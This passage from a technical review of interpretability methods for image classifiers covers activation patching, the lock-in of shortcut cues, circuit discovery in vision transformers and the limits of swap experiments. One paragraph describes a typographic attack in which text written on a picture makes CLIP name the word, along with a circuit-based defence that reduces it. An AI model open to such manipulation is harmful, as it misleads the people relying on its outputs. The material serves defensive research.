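where z is the raw score of the class that the network predicted for the original picture.

For example, suppose the score for "waterbird" is 8 on a water background and 5 on a land background. If a swap after layer 3 lowers the score from 8 to 5.3, W is 0.9. If a swap after layer 9 lowers it only to 7.7, W is 0.1. Wang and Lu consider a cue locked in from the first layer at which W is at most 0.2 and stays there for three layers in a row.

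| Dataset and network | Cues that lock in | Median depth of lock-in | Locality falls before lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 61% | 84.7% |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | 93.1% | 57% | 88.5% |
| UrbanCars, ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 66% | 79.6% |
| UrbanCars, ViT-B/16 | 89.4% | 62% | 82.9% |

So in most cases, the difference between the runs first spreads beyond the cue's location, and then a change at that location stops having much effect somewhat past the middle of the network.

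In the paper's subtitle, "Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed", "removed" means removed from the internal states at the cue's location, partway through the calculation. Removing the cue from the picture lowered the score by at least 0.5 in every case studied, because Wang and Lu kept only the pairs in which it did. About half of the usable pairs (51.4%) met this condition. Swaps made later in the calculation fail because information about the cue has already reached other parts of the network.

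Some lock-in is unavoidable in the transformer. The class token has no location in the picture, so Wang and Lu never swapped it. If the answer depends only on that token, W must be 0 after the last layer, so the informative result is how early W falls.

The ResNet has no class token, and its final step averages the features from all locations, so W at the last layer equals the share of the cue's effect that comes from the cue's locations. If W is still below 0.2 at that layer, more than 80% of the background's effect on the score comes from positions on the bird. A heat map based on a late layer, such as Grad-CAM, could highlight the bird even though the score depends on the water.

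Wang and Lu tested several other explanations. Replacing a background with another of the same type did not produce the same pattern, nor did swapping random regions of the same size as the cue. The random-region control provides little evidence about backgrounds, though, because it requires an equally large area outside the cue, which cannot exist if the cue covers more than half of the picture. Swapping an area somewhat larger than the cue delayed lock-in but did not prevent it.

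The exact figures depend on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.2, 89.9% of cues locked in, at a median depth of 62%, averaged over the four rows. The figures were 78.6% and 69% with a cut-off of 0.1, and 94.1% and 56% with a cut-off of 0.3. They also depend on the choice of partner. Wang and Lu compared two ways of choosing the replacement background for 2,312 pictures, and the onset typically differed by 11% of the network's depth.

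Evidence Reset, a correction from the same paper, replaces the states at the cue's location with a reconstruction of what they would be without the cue. A small network trained only on examples from layers before lock-in chooses the layer. The correction raised worst-group accuracy from 75.8% to 93.8% on Waterbirds and from 47.7% to 77.3% on UrbanCars. The size of the Waterbirds gain is uncertain, because another test in the paper gives 85.4% for the corrected network with accurate cue outlines. Someone has to supply the outline of the cue, so the method cannot discover an unknown shortcut.

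Comparing Evidence Reset with other corrections gives further evidence that a cue's effect on the network's predictions doesn't depend only on how well a probe can detect it. LEACE alters activations so that linear probes can no longer detect a concept. Applied at the cue's location, it reduced a probe's accuracy from 92.4% to 50.9%, about chance, but the network's predictions still kept 28% of their original distance from the predictions without the cue. Evidence Reset left the cue slightly easier to detect, with a probe accuracy of 53.7%, but reduced the remaining distance to 16%.

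### From cutting connections to circuits

Some earlier work intervened on a network's weights instead of its activations. In 2024, Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues, in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, introduced path interventions, which weaken or cut the connections leaving one node. A node is a single neuron or a channel of a convolutional layer. The method starts at the output for one class and works backwards:

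1. Cut the connections from one node to the class output and record how the class score changes on many pictures of that class.
2. Use a t-test at the 5% level to decide whether the average change differs from zero.
3. Mark the node as critical if the score falls significantly.
4. Move back one layer and repeat the test, cutting only connections that lead to critical nodes.

The result is a graph of critical nodes for each class. To check its stability, Ahmad and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times on four larger networks, weakening the connections by different amounts instead of cutting them. Between 98% and 100% of the nodes appeared every time.

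Arithmetic guarantees this agreement for the last layer. The class score is a weighted sum, so in every picture, halving a weight has exactly half the effect of deleting it. A t-test divides the average effect by a measure of its spread, and both are halved, so the result stays the same. The test also doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a node with a tiny but consistent effect passes. Other nodes pass by chance; in a layer of 84, as in the small digit classifier that Ahmad and colleagues use as an illustration, about four would show a significant change even if none had any effect on average.

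Newer methods patch activations to explain pictures or trace connections. *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, a 2026 paper by Izadi and colleagues, scores the patches of a picture. As Wang and Lu describe it, the method estimates a patch's causal contribution by inserting its internal representation into a neutral visual context. This resembles a sufficiency test in which the rest of the picture is made neutral instead of black. However, the counting experiment shows that a middle-layer token can carry information from elsewhere in the picture, so a patch's high score may be partly due to its surroundings.

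In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) look for the connections that a vision transformer needs to recognise a class. A transformer's components are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. Each component adds its output to a running sum, and later components take their input from that sum. An analyst can therefore change what one component contributes to another without changing what it contributes to the rest. Żukowska and colleagues call the link between two components an edge. A circuit is a set of edges that is enough to perform a task.

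Their method, Vi-CD, uses 128 correctly classified pictures of a class. Each has a copy in which an inpainting model has filled in the place of the object. The input to component v is then

input(v) = Σ_u [k_uv · r_u(x) + (1 − k_uv) · r_u(x̃)],

where r_u(x) is what component u contributes for the original picture, and r_u(x̃) is what it contributes for the copy. The switch k_uv is 1 if the edge from u to v belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise. Vi-CD starts with all the edges in the circuit and turns them off one at a time. If the score for the correct class barely changes, the edge stays off.

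On a ViT-B, the remaining circuits had nearly perfect accuracy with fewer than 10% of the edges. The best competing method, EAP-IG, needed about ten times as many edges for similar accuracy. Related classes shared more edges than unrelated ones. For example, the circuit for "revolver" overlapped most with those for rifles.

The 10% figure needs care because the other 90% of the edges still carry activations from the same photograph without the object, including everything the network has computed about the background. A circuit for a waterbird could be accurate partly because the other edges still supply information about the water. Żukowska and colleagues exclude background pathways on purpose because they want circuits that recognise objects. An auditor looking for a background shortcut would need image pairs in which the object stays the same and the background changes, as in Wang and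 Lu's experiments.

Circuits that Vi-CD found for the same class from different samples of pictures had a Jaccard similarity (the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of the two circuits) of 0.6 to 0.8. Two circuits of 100 edges each with a similarity of 0.6 share 75 edges. Żukowska and colleagues think the network has several overlapping ways to do the same job. If so, an edge missing from one circuit may still be part of another that works equally well.

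Żukowska and colleagues' strongest causal evidence comes from using circuits to change a model's behaviour. An attacker can make CLIP name a word instead of the object in a picture by writing the word on the picture. They found circuits for 13 such words and, at the components in those circuits, removed the part of the activations associated with the attack. With large text, the attack's success rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Random circuits of the same size did not give this result. For text in a frame around the picture, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell further, from 57.1% to 49.9%.

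Testing every edge takes a lot of computation, so many researchers estimate the effect of a swap from gradients, but these estimates can be badly wrong. EAP, the simplest such method in the comparison, did hardly better on the ViT-B than removing edges at random. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.089 between estimated and actual patching effects in π0.5, a model that controls robots. Swapping in activations from another picture is often too large a change to predict from a gradient.

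### Unnatural states, compensation and names

A swap can create a state that no real picture would produce, because it joins activations from two different runs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* found that common interventions push activations away from their natural distribution. Some of these shifts are harmless, because the rest of the network does not respond to them. Others can activate pathways that are inactive on natural inputs, in which case the experiment shows behavior the network doesn't normally produce. The paper proposes a training penalty that keeps altered states closer to natural ones.

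The choice of replacement activations affects the result, much as the choice of fill colour does in a photograph. In Wang and Lu's comparison, setting the activations at the cue's location to zero left the predictions at 47% of their original distance from the predictions without the cue. Using average activations left 38%, and using activations from the matching picture left 19%. An analyst who used only zeros could have concluded that much of the cue's influence lay elsewhere. Matching pictures are probably the best available choice, although combining activations from two pictures still creates an artificial state.

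Compensation by other components is harder to rule out. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect patching assigns to one component also includes its interactions with other components. Suppose two attention heads each detect a bicycle, and either is enough to produce the label. Copying one head's output into the run without a bicycle produces the label, but replacing that output in the run with a bicycle doesn't change the label, because the other head still detects the bicycle. Patching in both directions reveals this discrepancy, and patching both heads together would explain it.

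Swapping too little can also hide an effect, so a null result from a narrow swap is weak evidence that a network doesn't use some piece of information. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested nine models that answer questions about pictures. Copying only the last token, a common choice for language models, left 90% to 98% of the answers unchanged. Copying all the tokens had a much larger effect. Nearly all of that effect came from the image tokens, since copying only the text tokens changed at most 2% of answers.

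A swap that changes the prediction doesn't show what the activations represent, so researchers usually infer that from the difference between the two pictures. Water and land backgrounds also differ in colour, brightness and texture, so a state that changes the prediction may respond to blue rather than to water. In Vi-CD's pairs, one picture lacks the object but also contains inpainted pixels, and some edges in the network may respond to those pixels.

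In the counting network, middle-layer tokens influence the answer but don't store the count accurately. Copying one token changed the answer from 1 to 2, which could suggest that the token stores the count. But in a test with four objects, Huang and Chang copied the rectangle's token into a run where only the rectangle was present, and the answer rose to 2 instead of 4. Copying one square's token as well raised it to 3 at most, and adding a second square's token never produced a 4.

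Causal abstraction can test the name given to an internal state more strictly, by checking what the name implies for other pictures. If a state represents water, copying it from a picture of a grey lake should have the same effect as copying it from a picture of a blue sea, while copying the corresponding state from a picture of a field under a blue sky should have a different effect.
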